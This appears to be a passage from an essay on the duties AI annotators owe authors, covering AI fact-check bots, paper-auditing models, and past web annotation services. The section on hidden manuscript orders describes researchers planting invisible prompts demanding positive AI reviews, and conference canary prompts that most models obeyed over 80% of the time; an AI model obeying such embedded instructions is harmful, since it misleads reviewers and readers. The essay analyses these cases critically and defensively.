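How well an author can answer depends on their role at the publication. Arellano was a staff columnist and answered in the same newspaper within three days. Williams, an outside contributor with no regular column there, could only write to the editors or join the readers' comments.

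Outside observers can overlook the author as well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 964*, a public record of the Klan episode, names Perplexity as the developer and the newspaper and Soon-Shiong as deployers. It lists the newspaper, its readers and the general public as the injured parties, but not Arellano, although the disputed text appeared under his column.

### What a contract gives the author

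Four disputes at other publishers and sellers show how much depends on what the author's contract covers and who signed it.

At Law360, a legal news service owned by LexisNexis, the journalist reads the annotation before the story is published. In May 2025, management began requiring staff to run every story through an AI tool that flags supposedly biased sentences, shortly after a LexisNexis executive complained about liberal bias in coverage of the Trump administration. One story reported that no president in 60 years had mobilised a state's National Guard without a request from its governor. The tool flagged this factual sentence as a possible subtle criticism of the administration. More than 90% of the union's members signed a petition to make the tool voluntary. Unlike Arellano, a Law360 reporter can dispute a bad suggestion with an editor before any reader sees the story. But reporters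 cannot decline to use the tool, and those who expect certain sentences to cause trouble may stop writing them.

Politico's journalists had stronger protection in a union contract with clauses about AI. Management had to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would materially affect journalists' work, and people had to oversee any AI used in newsgathering. In 2024 Politico published AI-written live summaries of political events, including the Democratic National Convention. It later gave paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports from its journalism. The union took both products to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract's requirements for notice and human oversight. The ruling did not entitle an individual reporter to decide what the software wrote about a particular article.

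Book authors are further from the annotator. In December 2025 Amazon introduced Ask This Book in its Kindle app for iPhones and iPads. A reader can ask about the plot or a character and get an AI-written answer that avoids spoilers. Amazon said that the feature was always on and that neither authors nor publishers could opt out. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, argued that Amazon had in effect created an annotated edition and should have negotiated for the right to do so. Most authors with a publishing house have a contract with that house, which has its own contract with Amazon, so an author who objects has to persuade the publisher to raise the matter with its most important customer. Only the reader who asks sees the answer, so a mistake does less harm than one on a newspaper's website, but the author is also less likely to learn of it.

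The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, publishes research by members and non-members. Late in 2025 it added AI-written summaries to articles in its Digital Library, and authors complained that nobody had asked them and that some summaries were inaccurate. Research articles already come with an abstract, which the authors write and reviewers see. The publisher's summary therefore competes with the authors' own, and a careless reader may cite the wrong one. The ACM offered the summaries as part of a paid edition, so an author without a subscription could not check what the software had written. Authors who are ACM members can complain to officers they help elect, an influence that a freelance columnist lacks.

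In all of these cases the company running the annotator gives the orders. At the Los Angeles Times, the orders came chiefly from the owner, who decided that the tool should exist and what it was for, though he did not follow its daily work. Particle and Perplexity supplied software for a purpose the newspaper had chosen. Readers could press a button but not ask their own questions, so they had less control than someone who tags Grok. The newspaper's journalists did not help write the annotations and, according to their union, could not check them.

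A contract lets the author make demands of the publisher, but it does not give the author's words authority over the annotator. Most of what an author can obtain has to be in writing beforehand. Unionized staff can bargain for notice and human review, as Politico's did, while an outside contributor would have to ask for a clause about annotations before submitting an article, and risk losing the commission. The clause would also have to cover tools that do not exist yet. Arellano had correctly predicted that any AI the newspaper used on its opinion pages would "self-immolate" when it processed one of his columns, but those pages had no annotator for him to object to when he wrote the one about Anaheim.

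## What does an annotator owe the author?

Most people whose work an AI annotates have no contract with the AI's deployer. A stranger whose post attracts a note on X, or a scientist whose paper a program audits, has no contractual right to notice or review. If the deployer owes such an author anything, it is because of the harm an annotation can do. Strictly speaking, the obligation is the deployer's, since software cannot apologise or make amends, but it is convenient to speak of what an annotator owes.

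### Six duties

| What goes wrong | Duty to the author | Do readers have the same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The annotation rebuts something the author did not write | State the author's claim correctly | Yes |
| The annotation contradicts an accurate statement | Have evidence before contradicting | Yes |
| A trivial slip looks like a serious falsehood | Keep the annotation in proportion to the error | Yes |
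| The author does not know about the annotation | Notify the author | No |
| The author knows, but cannot answer where readers will look | Allow a reply | Partly |
| A wrong annotation stays up, or has already spread | Correct the mistake and repair its effects | Yes, except for repairing the author's reputation |

Several of these failures have already come up. The Los Angeles Times tool produced a warning against giving up rights that Joan C. Williams had not proposed to give up. OpenErrata underlined "almost one year" because the event was eight months old.

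One way to tell whom a duty protects is to ask whether the author could waive it. A columnist may tell a newspaper to stop sending notifications, and nobody else has grounds to complain if it does. But a columnist's permission to misquote them doesn't release anyone from the duty to quote accurately, because a misquotation would still mislead readers. Similarly, a fact-check of a speech has to be accurate even if the speaker died long ago and can't be notified.

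By this test, a deployer that cares only about readers already has reason to represent authors correctly, look for evidence, keep a sense of proportion and remove mistakes. Notifying the author needs a separate justification, because only the author has a claim to be notified. Allowing a reply serves both the author and readers, who can learn from it.

An author can fairly demand more than honesty towards readers. A label warning that AI makes mistakes may be enough for readers, but it does not help an author whose accurate work carries a false correction.

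### The No Kings note

On 18 October 2025, large crowds joined "No Kings" protests across the United States, and MSNBC showed aerial footage of the one in Boston. An AI bot on X then proposed a note under an MSNBC clip, claiming the footage came from a 2017 protest. Only certain users could see the draft, and raters never approved it. Screenshots spread anyway, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post accusing Democrats of circulating old footage.

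The footage was genuine. In the PolitiFact fact-check *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, Jacobson and Tuquero (2025) used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had aired it that Saturday at about 11:35 a.m. Four Boston stations had shown similar views of the crowd.

Meeting the duty to have evidence would have prevented the harm. The Alaska Current (2025) quotes the BBC's verification team, which found that the note's three links were about protests in Boston in 2017 and didn't support the claim that the aerial footage was old. X's entry trial for bots tests whether links work, but a working link can lead to a page about something else. If the bot had checked each page against the exact sentence it was cited for, it would have found no evidence and had no reason to write a note.

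Making the draft more proportionate would not have helped much, because it was already fairly mild. In the screenshot that Lead Stories reproduced, the bot acknowledged that the day's rally "was indeed a large event", but the person who posted the screenshot captioned it "the biggest FRAUD in American history".

Notifying MSNBC might have worked if the bot had waited for an answer. MSNBC knew when it had recorded the footage, and a spokesperson told Snopes that it was from the day of the protest. But Jacobson and Tuquero also asked MSNBC and got no response. An annotator that relies on the author to catch its mistakes will sometimes publish them because the author's press office didn't reply in time.

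The bot eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its own wrong note, and Cruz's post disappeared. But by then some replies from Grok, xAI's chatbot, had repeated the false date, apparently taking it from the unapproved draft. Grok had treated another AI's unchecked work as evidence, which is a second failure of the same duty.

X's approval rule worked as designed and kept the note off the post, but people shared the screenshot even though it included the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". A draft that many volunteers can see is public in practice, so a bot's developer needs to check the evidence before submitting a note and not count on the raters to stop a bad one. MSNBC was also lucky that other stations had footage to back it up. Someone who had filmed the same crowd alone on a phone would have found it much harder to disprove the note.

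### What annotations do to authors

The clearest measured effect is a loss of audience. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared each noted post with a "synthetic control", a blend of other posts that estimates how it would have done without the note. After 48 hours, noted posts had on average about 160,000 fewer views than their controls, with a 95% confidence interval of about 104,000 to 215,000. A few very popular posts can raise such an average, so a typical author probably loses far less.

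Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one group of researchers first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% and later found no effect on engagement. Timing may explain part of this, because a note that arrives after most people have seen a post can't reduce its spread much.

Authors also delete posts more often once a note appears. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared posts whose notes scored just above X's threshold for display with posts whose notes fell just short. Displaying a note raised the odds of deletion by 103.4%. If 10% of authors would delete their posts without a displayed note, about 18% would delete them with one.

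These outcomes are mostly good when a post is false. But readers who trust a mistaken note will probably react the same way, so someone who writes an accurate post can expect to lose a similar share of the audience and may delete something true. The studies did not examine accurate posts with mistaken notes separately.

A note's effects can also outlast the note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes, 13,202 in all, later disappeared, more often on posts about health or politics. Many of those notes may have been correct, since a note comes down whenever later ratings lower its score below the threshold. But the author does not get the lost views back. X already alerts people who liked, reposted or replied to a post when a note appears on it, and it could tell the same people when a note turns out to be wrong.

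Chuai and colleagues analysed more than two million replies to 1,841 posts on X and found that displaying a note on a post increased anger in the replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% (*Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts on Social Media*). However, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the research, cites a finding that users who receive a note often gain followers, particularly if they had few before.

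Correction can also change what authors do next, sometimes for the worse. In a field experiment published in 2021, Mosleh and colleagues replied publicly to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, giving them links to fact-checking websites. Afterwards, the users' retweets came from lower-quality and more partisan sources and contained more toxic language. The posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly. The researchers suggested that a public correction shifts people's attention from accuracy to the social side of the exchange.

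*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which people whose online comments received negative feedback went on to write worse ones. Neither study tested private messages, so we can only guess that telling authors privately would avoid this reaction. But if public correction makes some people share worse material, readers also have an interest in how annotators treat authors.

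### Fifty thousand psychology papers

Ten years ago, psychologists argued about notice and reply over a much simpler program called Statcheck. It finds statistical results in the text of a paper and recalculates the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as the researchers' if there were no real effect. It flags an inconsistency when the reported p-value does not fit the other numbers.

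In 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, ran the program statcheck on more than 50,000 papers. He posted a report on each one to PubPeer, a website for discussing published research that is best known for allegations of misconduct. Authors received an email about the report even if statcheck had found nothing wrong, according to Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*.

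Some authors with clean reports were pleased and shared them on Twitter, according to Motherboard. Dorothy Bishop, a prominent psychologist at Oxford, was irritated when she was told that people were discussing one of her papers and found only a comment reporting zero errors. Hartgerink answered that reviewing published work should include endorsing what is sound. That is a fair point, and most annotators give accurate authors no such endorsement. But even a favourable report can look like an accusation on a site where people expect accusations.

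The German Psychological Society made the authors' case in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), objecting that the screening had taken place without their knowledge, that they could not check or comment on the results before publication, and that false alarms were hard to remove from PubPeer. Hartgerink's email did not answer these objections, because it came after the report was public. The Society wanted authors to be able to check the results and comment first, and false positives to be taken down at once.

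Its concern about false positives was well founded. Statcheck flagged two papers by Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist in Kaiserslautern, mostly because he had adjusted his p-values in a standard way that the program did not recognise. In a comment on the Retraction Watch article, he wrote that statcheck seemed to flag papers that made a necessary correction and clear papers that left it out.

An author with a flagged paper needs to know how often the flags are right. Overall accuracy mainly reflects how often a tool leaves sound work alone. The developers' website for statcheck gives an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9% in classifying the results it extracts, while a summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, cites a reanalysis in which only 60.4% of statcheck's flags were correct. Both can be true because most reported results are fine. In the reanalysis, statcheck's overall accuracy was 95.9%, and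 a program that flagged nothing would have reached about 95.4%. Bishop had told Retraction Watch that 99% accuracy would be fine but that 90% would make her "really unhappy".

Statcheck caused less trouble when it was run before publication. Since the beginning of 2017, the publisher PsychOpen has run it on every accepted research article and asked the authors to correct any inconsistencies before the article is published. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of the author's time and never reaches a reader.

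### Auditing papers with language models

Language models can look for many more kinds of error. The Black Spatula Project is named after a study that alarmed people about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen tools and contained a simple calculation error. *No more calculation errors?* (heise online) reports that the project's volunteers had analysed about 500 papers by early 2025, with false alarms in roughly 10% of cases. A second project, YesNoError, analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months and listed those with supposed errors on its website, mostly before a person had checked the errors. Nick Brown, a research-integrity specialist, examined 40 of the listed papers for *Nature* and found 14 false positives.

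Both projects lacked experts to verify the results. The Black Spatula Project asked specialists to volunteer, while YesNoError planned to reward checkers with cryptocurrency. Black Spatula's founder, Steve Newman, called finding such experts the biggest bottleneck. YesNoError had in effect left authors to check the flags themselves or let them stand.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 check 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas. Human reviewers checked 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 errors the researchers had planted. Some false alarms came from the software that converted pages to text. In one case, it dropped a square root sign, which made a correct formula wrong.

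The system flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and averaged 4.66 per paper. If about 17% of flags are wrong, publishing them all would mean nearly one false accusation per paper. Most of the real mistakes were minor, so publicly marking nearly every paper would also do little to help readers decide which ones to distrust.

Bianchi and colleagues published overall rates and paraphrased their examples without naming the papers. This protected the authors but left readers of those papers unaware of the errors. One paper had a theorem that is false as stated, and in another a single mistake invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Errors this serious should be noted alongside the work, once an expert has confirmed them and the authors have had a chance to respond.

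A larger public audit in November 2026 did name papers. A website run by Casey Handmer listed 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026, *In defense of astrophysics*) objected that many were the AI's own errors, which experts could spot quickly. The announcement described an audit of 50,000 papers, but most of these had only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, and the 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659. The first item on the list was a claim that a paper overstated how well its simulations matched observations. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who reviewed the claim for Durrett, thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. Durrett complained that people were now spending their time fixing the AI's mistakes.

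Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reported for the Russian science magazine N + 1 that language models had beaten people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. A model that finds known errors may still report errors in papers that have none, so a high score does not protect their authors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore measured both detection and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and also ran each of twelve AI reviewers on clean copies.

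Careful use of the same technology can work without harming anyone. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician, describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed every one. He also asked it about a calculation in one of his own papers that had long worried him, and it found a mistake in a proof. The sample was small, and one expert checked it in fields he knew, but no author had to answer a false alarm.

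People make mistakes too. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an AI audit and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors in both audits. So when an annotator and an author disagree, neither should be assumed correct.

### What changes when authors can answer first

One conference has tested notice and reply with an AI auditor. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had AI agents check whether the code for 36 accepted papers reproduced the published figures and tables. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist explaining which results their code could reproduce, how long it took to run and what data they could not share. The agents proposed requests for clarification or repair, which people approved before the authors saw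 them. The authors could then reply or revise their code. An agent then checked again, and a person decided whether to close the matter.

The process produced 20 requests about ten papers, and reviewers eventually closed all of them, although they could not confirm full reproduction in every case. The authors' explanations mattered from the start. The code failed to produce a result in 85 checks, and the agents decided that 68 of these did not justify contacting the authors, for example because the full experiment would have taken too long. An annotator that published every failure would have embarrassed many authors for no good reason.

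Dong and colleagues then repeated the audit of the ten papers with and without the completed checklists. The agents called for action by the authors in 71.8% of assessments when the checklists were blank and in 58.1% when they included the authors' explanations.

The drop shows that information from authors changes an AI's judgment, but not that every change was an improvement. An author can also talk a model out of a valid criticism. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers got better evaluations from a different AI checker by rewriting the authors' explanations without changing the papers. Their own agents compared what authors said with the code, which makes such persuasion harder. The annotator should therefore treat an author's reply as information to investigate, much as OpenAI's models should treat quoted text, and keep its correction if the evidence doesn't support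 the reply.

Authors can reply quickly. In one case an author answered a reviewer's question within six hours, and the reviewer closed the issue within 15 hours of asking. But that author had a strong incentive, because the conference would not publish papers with unresolved issues. Someone whose old post gets an AI note has much less reason to cooperate.

### Reviews, replies and corrections elsewhere

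Platforms mostly let authors object after their work has been annotated. When an author on X requests another review of a visible note, X asks more contributors to rate it, but nobody has to consider the author's evidence. Under the fact-checking programme that Meta ended in the United States in 2025, an author could correct a post or dispute the rating with the fact-checking organisation that had issued it. The author could argue the case to a person, but the organisation was reviewing its own decision.

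Journalists usually contact people before publishing serious allegations about them. Jacobson and Tuquero did so with Cruz, whose office had not responded by the time they published. The subject gets no veto, and setting a deadline lets the journalist publish without a reply. Asking also protects the journalist, who may learn of a mistake before publication.

Whether authors have a right to publish a reply is a separate question. Florida once required newspapers to print replies from election candidates they had attacked, but the US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* in 1974 because the government may not dictate what a newspaper prints. British newspapers that have signed up to the Editors' Code accept a milder duty to give a fair opportunity to reply to significant inaccuracies when reasonably called for. An American platform can still choose to let authors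 reply, and space is much less scarce on a website than in a printed newspaper.

Fact-checkers have the most developed rules on correcting errors. The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the field, requires its members to publish a corrections policy, correct mistakes openly and try to ensure that readers see the corrected version. The bot that misdated the MSNBC footage met part of this standard by acknowledging its error, but it could not reach everyone who had seen the screenshot.

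### Does criticism of public work need notice?

Many people will object that anyone who publishes something invites criticism. A theatre critic does not warn the playwright, and a scholar can rebut a book without writing to its author. If critics had to give notice, politicians and companies could use the delay to prepare a counterattack or threaten a lawsuit, while readers went on believing false claims.

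This is right about permission, which no author should be able to withhold, and about urgent cases. Grok usually answers within a minute, and waiting an hour for the author's comments would defeat the purpose when a false rumour is spreading.

Leaving corrections to authors and journals would not work either. Columbia University researchers scanned 2.5 million papers for references to works that do not exist, using several filters to remove false positives, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. R&D World reports that only 1.6% of the flagged papers had since been retracted or corrected, and that none of the corrections dealt with the references.

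But an AI annotation differs from a review. A critic has normally read the work, signs the review and publishes it somewhere else. An AI annotator can mark 50,000 works in a few weeks, and it often puts its verdict next to the text, where it looks like part of the page. A critic also has a reason to check first, because a mistake could damage their reputation, while software has no such reason unless its deployer supplies one.

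An annotator can also notify the author without delaying the annotation. Sending an automatic message when the annotation appears takes almost no effort, and it lets the author answer while people are still reading. X normally alerts an author when someone calls Grok in a reply to their post, but OpenErrata doesn't alert an author when it underlines their article. Waiting for an answer makes sense when the text is old, the charge is serious and nobody will come to harm in the meantime, as with most research papers. An annotator doesn't need to notify the author about a private answer in a reader's side panel.

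Deployers can also notify authors too often. Bishop's complaint was partly about an email that gave her nothing to do, and an author who gets a message about every misplaced comma will soon ignore them all. A deployer should therefore confirm that an error is real and significant before contacting anyone, a check it already owes to readers.

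## Can an author instruct the annotator or refuse it?

An author can address an annotator by writing a message into the text. The message might be an order ("give this article a good review"), information ("this article is satire") or a request ("please do not annotate this page").

An annotator has no reason to obey an order of this kind, because quoted text has no authority in the chain of command. It should treat information from the author as evidence and check it where it can. An author's request that other people leave a piece of writing alone is harder to deal with, because whether they should depends on what strangers may fairly do with published work.

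One sentence can mix all of these, as in "Please don't fact-check this, it's a short story". The annotator should find out whether the text is fiction. If it is, there is nothing to check, and the annotator can leave the story alone without following the author's instructions.

### Orders hidden in manuscripts

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in papers they posted online. People could not see the text, but a language model would read it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Fifteen contained only a demand for a positive review, a recommendation to accept the paper, or both. The other three contained instructions on which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number was probably higher, because authors could hide an instruction during peer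 review and delete it before making the paper public.

One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. Lin answers that a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as to review a different paper, whereas these instructions would all have benefited the author. The argument is convincing about the wording but less so about intent, since Lin also suspects that some authors copied the wording from others without much thought.

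The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI conferences, called such prompts scientific misconduct. Reviewers were not supposed to use AI to write reviews, but ICML's *Publication Ethics* rejects this as an excuse. Offering a reviewer a bribe is likewise wrong even though the reviewer isn't allowed to take it. The organisers found a handful of cases among the papers they had accepted for 2025. With the conference about a week away, they let the papers stand and reported the authors to ICML's board.

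A year later the organisers themselves hid instructions in every submitted paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that invisible text told any AI to use two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. Among reviewers who had promised not to use AI, 506 people submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases. ICML rejected 497 papers because the author responsible for reviewing on the paper's behalf had broken the promise. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every case.

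NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did the same, which caused some confusion. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he assumed its authors had planted the hidden text. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. Sara Atito, an author and reviewer, found the same prompt in the conference's copy of her paper.

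Atito's experience points to a practical reason, besides the risk that authors will cheat, for giving such orders no authority. An annotator usually cannot tell who wrote an instruction it finds in a text. On a web page, it could have come from the author, the site's owner, an advertiser or a hacker.

But models do not reliably follow the rule. In tests shortly before ICML's submission deadline, most models obeyed the hidden text more than 80% of the time. The instruction was harmless, and the same models might have resisted a demand for praise more often. In a few informal trials, Lin found that hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. A deployer may therefore get some protection by giving its annotator a precise task, but relying on this would be unwise.

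An annotator that doesn't follow an author's instruction can still consider the fact that it was given. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that when an email contains instructions, Claude should not follow them, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to carry out what its principals want. By the same reasoning, an annotator that finds a hidden demand for praise in a paper should assess the paper as usual, and could reasonably tell its reader about the demand.

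### What the author knows

Authors often know things that an annotator would otherwise miss, such as when they wrote a piece, whether they meant it as a joke, where the figures came from and whether they have since changed their minds. At the machine learning conference that let authors explain their code to AI auditors, the explanations led the auditors to raise fewer problems.

Such a statement deserves more weight if someone can check it. The annotator can check "The full data are in the appendix" by looking there, but "Everything in this article is accurate" adds nothing. A claim that a piece is satire falls in between, because the author knows best what was intended but not how readers will take it. An invented news report can still mislead people if the word "satire" appears only at the bottom of another page.

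An annotator should generally give an author's explanation less weight if only software can read it than if it appears in a visible note. Readers of the article do not have the hidden explanation, and the author could be telling them one thing and the annotator another. The annotator should never use hidden text to declare a misleading passage clear.

### Refusal before AI

People began asking annotation services to leave their pages alone long before software could write the annotations. Third Voice, a browser add-on released in May 1999, let its users post notes on any web page. Other users saw markers on the page and could click them to read the notes. Third Voice kept the notes on its own server, so the page itself did not change.

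Website owners formed a group called "Say No to TV", which wanted to make users ask a site's permission before posting notes on it. One site owner complained on Low End Mac (1999) that Third Voice had not answered written requests to keep notes off sites. The campaign's examples of nasty notes came from sites including those of CNN, Dell and the White House, and the political scientists Margolis and Resnick (1999), in *Third Voice*, suspected it of protecting powerful organisations from criticism. They thought it "hardly democratic" to forbid comments that only people who went looking for them could see.

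Margolis and Resnick also predicted that Third Voice would have little effect because it required initiative, and most people just wanted to read what a site offered. Third Voice closed in 2001, mainly because too few people had installed it, according to Everything Is Miscellaneous' *Sidewiki*.

Microsoft's Smart Tags appeared without anyone having to request them. In 2001, test versions of Internet Explorer 6 compared the words on a page with lists from Microsoft and its partners, underlined matches with dotted purple lines and offered links. List Apart's *Much Ado About Smart Tags* describes how the word "Nice", on a rival travel agency's page about the French city, could lead to Microsoft's own travel site.

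Microsoft argued that users could turn the tags off and so decided for themselves what they saw. It also gave website owners a line of code that kept the tags off a page. Robin Gross, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that owners should not have to act to protect their own pages. A List Apart worried mainly that readers would not know where the links came from. It compared Microsoft to a shopkeeper who sticks official-looking labels on the goods in a competitor's shop before the customers arrive. BetaNews' *Microsoft Axes Smart Tags* reports that the company had already switched the feature off by default in its latest preview. eWeek's *Microsoft Yanks Smart Tags From XP* (2001) reports that it then dropped the feature in response to the complaints.

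Google tried a version with human comments, Sidewiki, in September 2009. It displayed the comments in a panel beside any web page to anyone who had installed the Google Toolbar. The media blogger Jeff Jarvis complained that Sidewiki took readers' comments away from his site and gave them to Google (Boulton, 2009, *Will Google Sidewiki Steal Traffic from Bloggers?*). Google replied that Sidewiki complemented sites' own comment sections and served sites that had none.

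Site owners had no official way to opt out of Google Sidewiki. Search Engine Roundtable's *Block Google Sidewiki Users From Commenting On Your Site* (2009) passed on a method that shut out every visitor who had the toolbar, which was an excessive way to avoid comments. The law firm Proskauer (2009) noted that owners who registered their site with Google could write the entry at the top of the panel, where every reader of the annotations would see their reply first. The earlier services had not offered this.

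### Ella Dawson and Genius

The argument became more personal in March 2016. Genius had begun as a website where fans explained rap lyrics, but by then its users could annotate any page on the web. A user typed Genius's address in front of the page's address, and Genius fetched the page through its own server and displayed a copy with the annotated passages highlighted.

In Glog's *Citation, Appropriation, and Fair Use*, the journalist Glenn Fleishman describes what happened to his friend Ella Dawson, who wrote a personal blog about living with herpes. Dawson had published a post asking journalists to stop calling people with such infections "sufferers". After an argument, she blocked someone on Twitter, and that person then annotated the post on Genius. The editor of News Genius, the company's news section, added hostile comments of her own.

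Dawson asked Genius to disable the tool on her site. The company refused, replying "But your blog is public!" and pointing out that people could also comment on Twitter and Facebook. A spokesperson told Dale (2016, *Genius Web Annotator vs. One Young Woman With a Blog*) that an opt-out would let publishers cut off conversations they disagreed with. "They heard me, but they did not listen," Dawson wrote to Dale. Genius users had also annotated a second post in which she set out her request.

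Others thought the complaint was overblown. Gawker's *The Outrage Over People Potentially Being Mean on News Genius Isn't News* (2016) pointed out that the notes were visible only to people who used a special address or had installed the add-on, so nobody would stumble on them. That is a fair reply to someone worried about their reputation, but Dawson had said that people were free to criticise her writing, and that seeing their thoughts pasted over her words felt like "a violation".

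Fleishman tried to explain the difference by separating citation from appropriation. A critic who cites a post links to it or quotes a little in criticism that stands on its own, while a company that appropriates a post puts all of it into a new product, as Genius did with its copies. Fleishman thought American law might well permit this as fair use, so the distinction works better as an explanation of why authors mind than as a legal argument.

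Genius added a button for reporting abuse after Katherine Clark, a member of Congress, wrote to the company about the problem, according to Ingram (2016), in *Genius*. At least one staff member agreed that personal blog posts probably shouldn't face the same scrutiny as professional journalism. A prominent user proposed that annotators leave alone any personal page whose owner had disabled or restricted comments. This was sensible, since many bloggers had already done this and would not have had to do anything more.

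Watters (2017), who writes about education technology, added a script to her websites that blocked Genius and Hypothesis, a non-profit annotation service. She had removed the comment sections in 2013 because of threats of sexual violence, and she did not want to be responsible for comments she might not see. She also disliked companies profiting from conversations about her work.

Watters was content for people to annotate her writing elsewhere. When critics accused her of trying to control how people used it, she replied in a follow-up post, "I was exerting control over my website" (Watters). Her articles carried a licence that let anyone copy them for non-commercial purposes. BoffoSocko's *Un-Annotated by Audrey Watters* records that one reader used this licence to post the full text of her announcement on another site, in order to annotate it there.

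This is a much smaller demand than a veto over criticism and easier to justify, because critics lose only one of the many places where they can write. It suits someone who owns a website, but a person who posts on X has no page of their own to exclude anyone from.

### What Hypothesis heard

Hypothesis treated the dispute as a problem for its product. Its founder, Dan Whaley, was taking part in the World Wide Web Consortium's work on a technical standard for annotation. Schepers (2016), a member of the consortium's staff, acknowledged that the group working on the standard had hardly discussed the social side, including whether sites should be able to opt in or out. Whaley (2016) replied that the question of "consent to be annotated" needed an answer. He saw some merit in the view that page owners have no standing to object because readers choose to add the overlay. But he thought this view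 did not account for the group's goal of getting annotation into browsers, where almost everyone would see it.

Hypothesis then interviewed 13 people, including software developers, researchers, its own users and people who had handled abuse at large platforms. In *Involving Page Owners in Annotation*, lenazun (2016) reports that many wanted page owners to be able to opt out, ideally for single articles as well as whole sites. Many also thought annotators should leave personal blogs alone unless the blogger had opted in.

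Several interviewees minded an overlay less than a proxied copy of the kind Genius made. A copy can circulate with the comments attached, draw visitors away from the original and distort the figures that advertisers rely on. Peter Seibel, an engineer at Twitter, thought the technical difference would stop mattering once a service became popular, because a large share of the page's readers would see the annotations either way.

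The interviewees disagreed most about a public-interest exception, under which the service could override an owner's stated preference if the material was important. Some thought this was a good compromise. Randi Lee Harper, who worked against online abuse, said it amounted to telling people "we think you should have consent but not really". It would also require the service to make moral decisions about individual pages, and Harper doubted that human moderators could keep up.

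Hypothesis gave no figures for these views and had picked many interviewees because they knew about abuse, so the results do not show what most authors want. They are more useful as a list of problems an opt-out would have to solve.

### Should authors have a veto?

The most serious objection to a veto is that it would help authors with the most to hide more than anyone else. Whaley asked his colleagues to imagine that the Turkish government opted all its websites out of annotation. An honest author who refuses avoids a few mistaken annotations but loses some useful corrections and perhaps a public confirmation, while a dishonest author escapes being found out. False claims would therefore probably be more common than usual on pages whose authors refused. Readers might then treat refusal as a sign of guilt, which would be unfair to someone like Dawson, who had other reasons for it.

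Genius is right that public writing is open to comment, but that doesn't establish that people may put their criticism on top of a blog post. Genius also pointed out that people could comment on Twitter or Facebook. If so, they would have lost little by respecting Dawson's wishes.

Readers would lose more from an author's refusal when a claim is false and dangerous. Someone who reads on a blog that a poisonous plant is edible may never see a rebuttal on another website, but they would see an annotation beside the claim as they read it. Its position makes the annotation valuable to this reader and intrusive to the author, so whether the author may refuse it must also depend on what the text says and who wrote it.

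Most people who favour an opt-out would deny it to institutions. Anika Gupta, one of the interviewees, thought that governments and the media should be "fair game". Dale's example of annotation at its best is a group of seven climate scientists who used Hypothesis in 2016 to annotate a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, adding sources and pointing out selective evidence. A national newspaper can defend itself, has a large audience and publishes such pieces to influence policy, whereas Dawson was an individual with a day job, writing about her own health. The essayist Alana Massey, whose work Genius users had also annotated, asked why they had chosen Dawson and not David Brooks, the New York Times columnist.

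But many authors are neither. Whaley mentioned a sceptic's personal blog that many people cite as evidence. Another interviewee, the researcher Larisa Mann, wanted exemptions for governments, newspapers and corporations, but warned that it was hard to write a policy or algorithm to determine who has power.

It may be easier to decide which claims to annotate than which people to exempt. A blogger's account of having an illness mainly concerns the blogger, so annotating it would do little for strangers. If the same blogger writes that a vaccine caused the illness, other parents may act on it, and a correction could help them whether or not the author is powerful. An annotator already has to decide which sentences contain a factual claim worth checking, so it could leave out personal matters without judging the author's status. It would sometimes make mistakes, but each would affect one sentence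 rather than exempt a whole website.

### When annotation costs almost nothing

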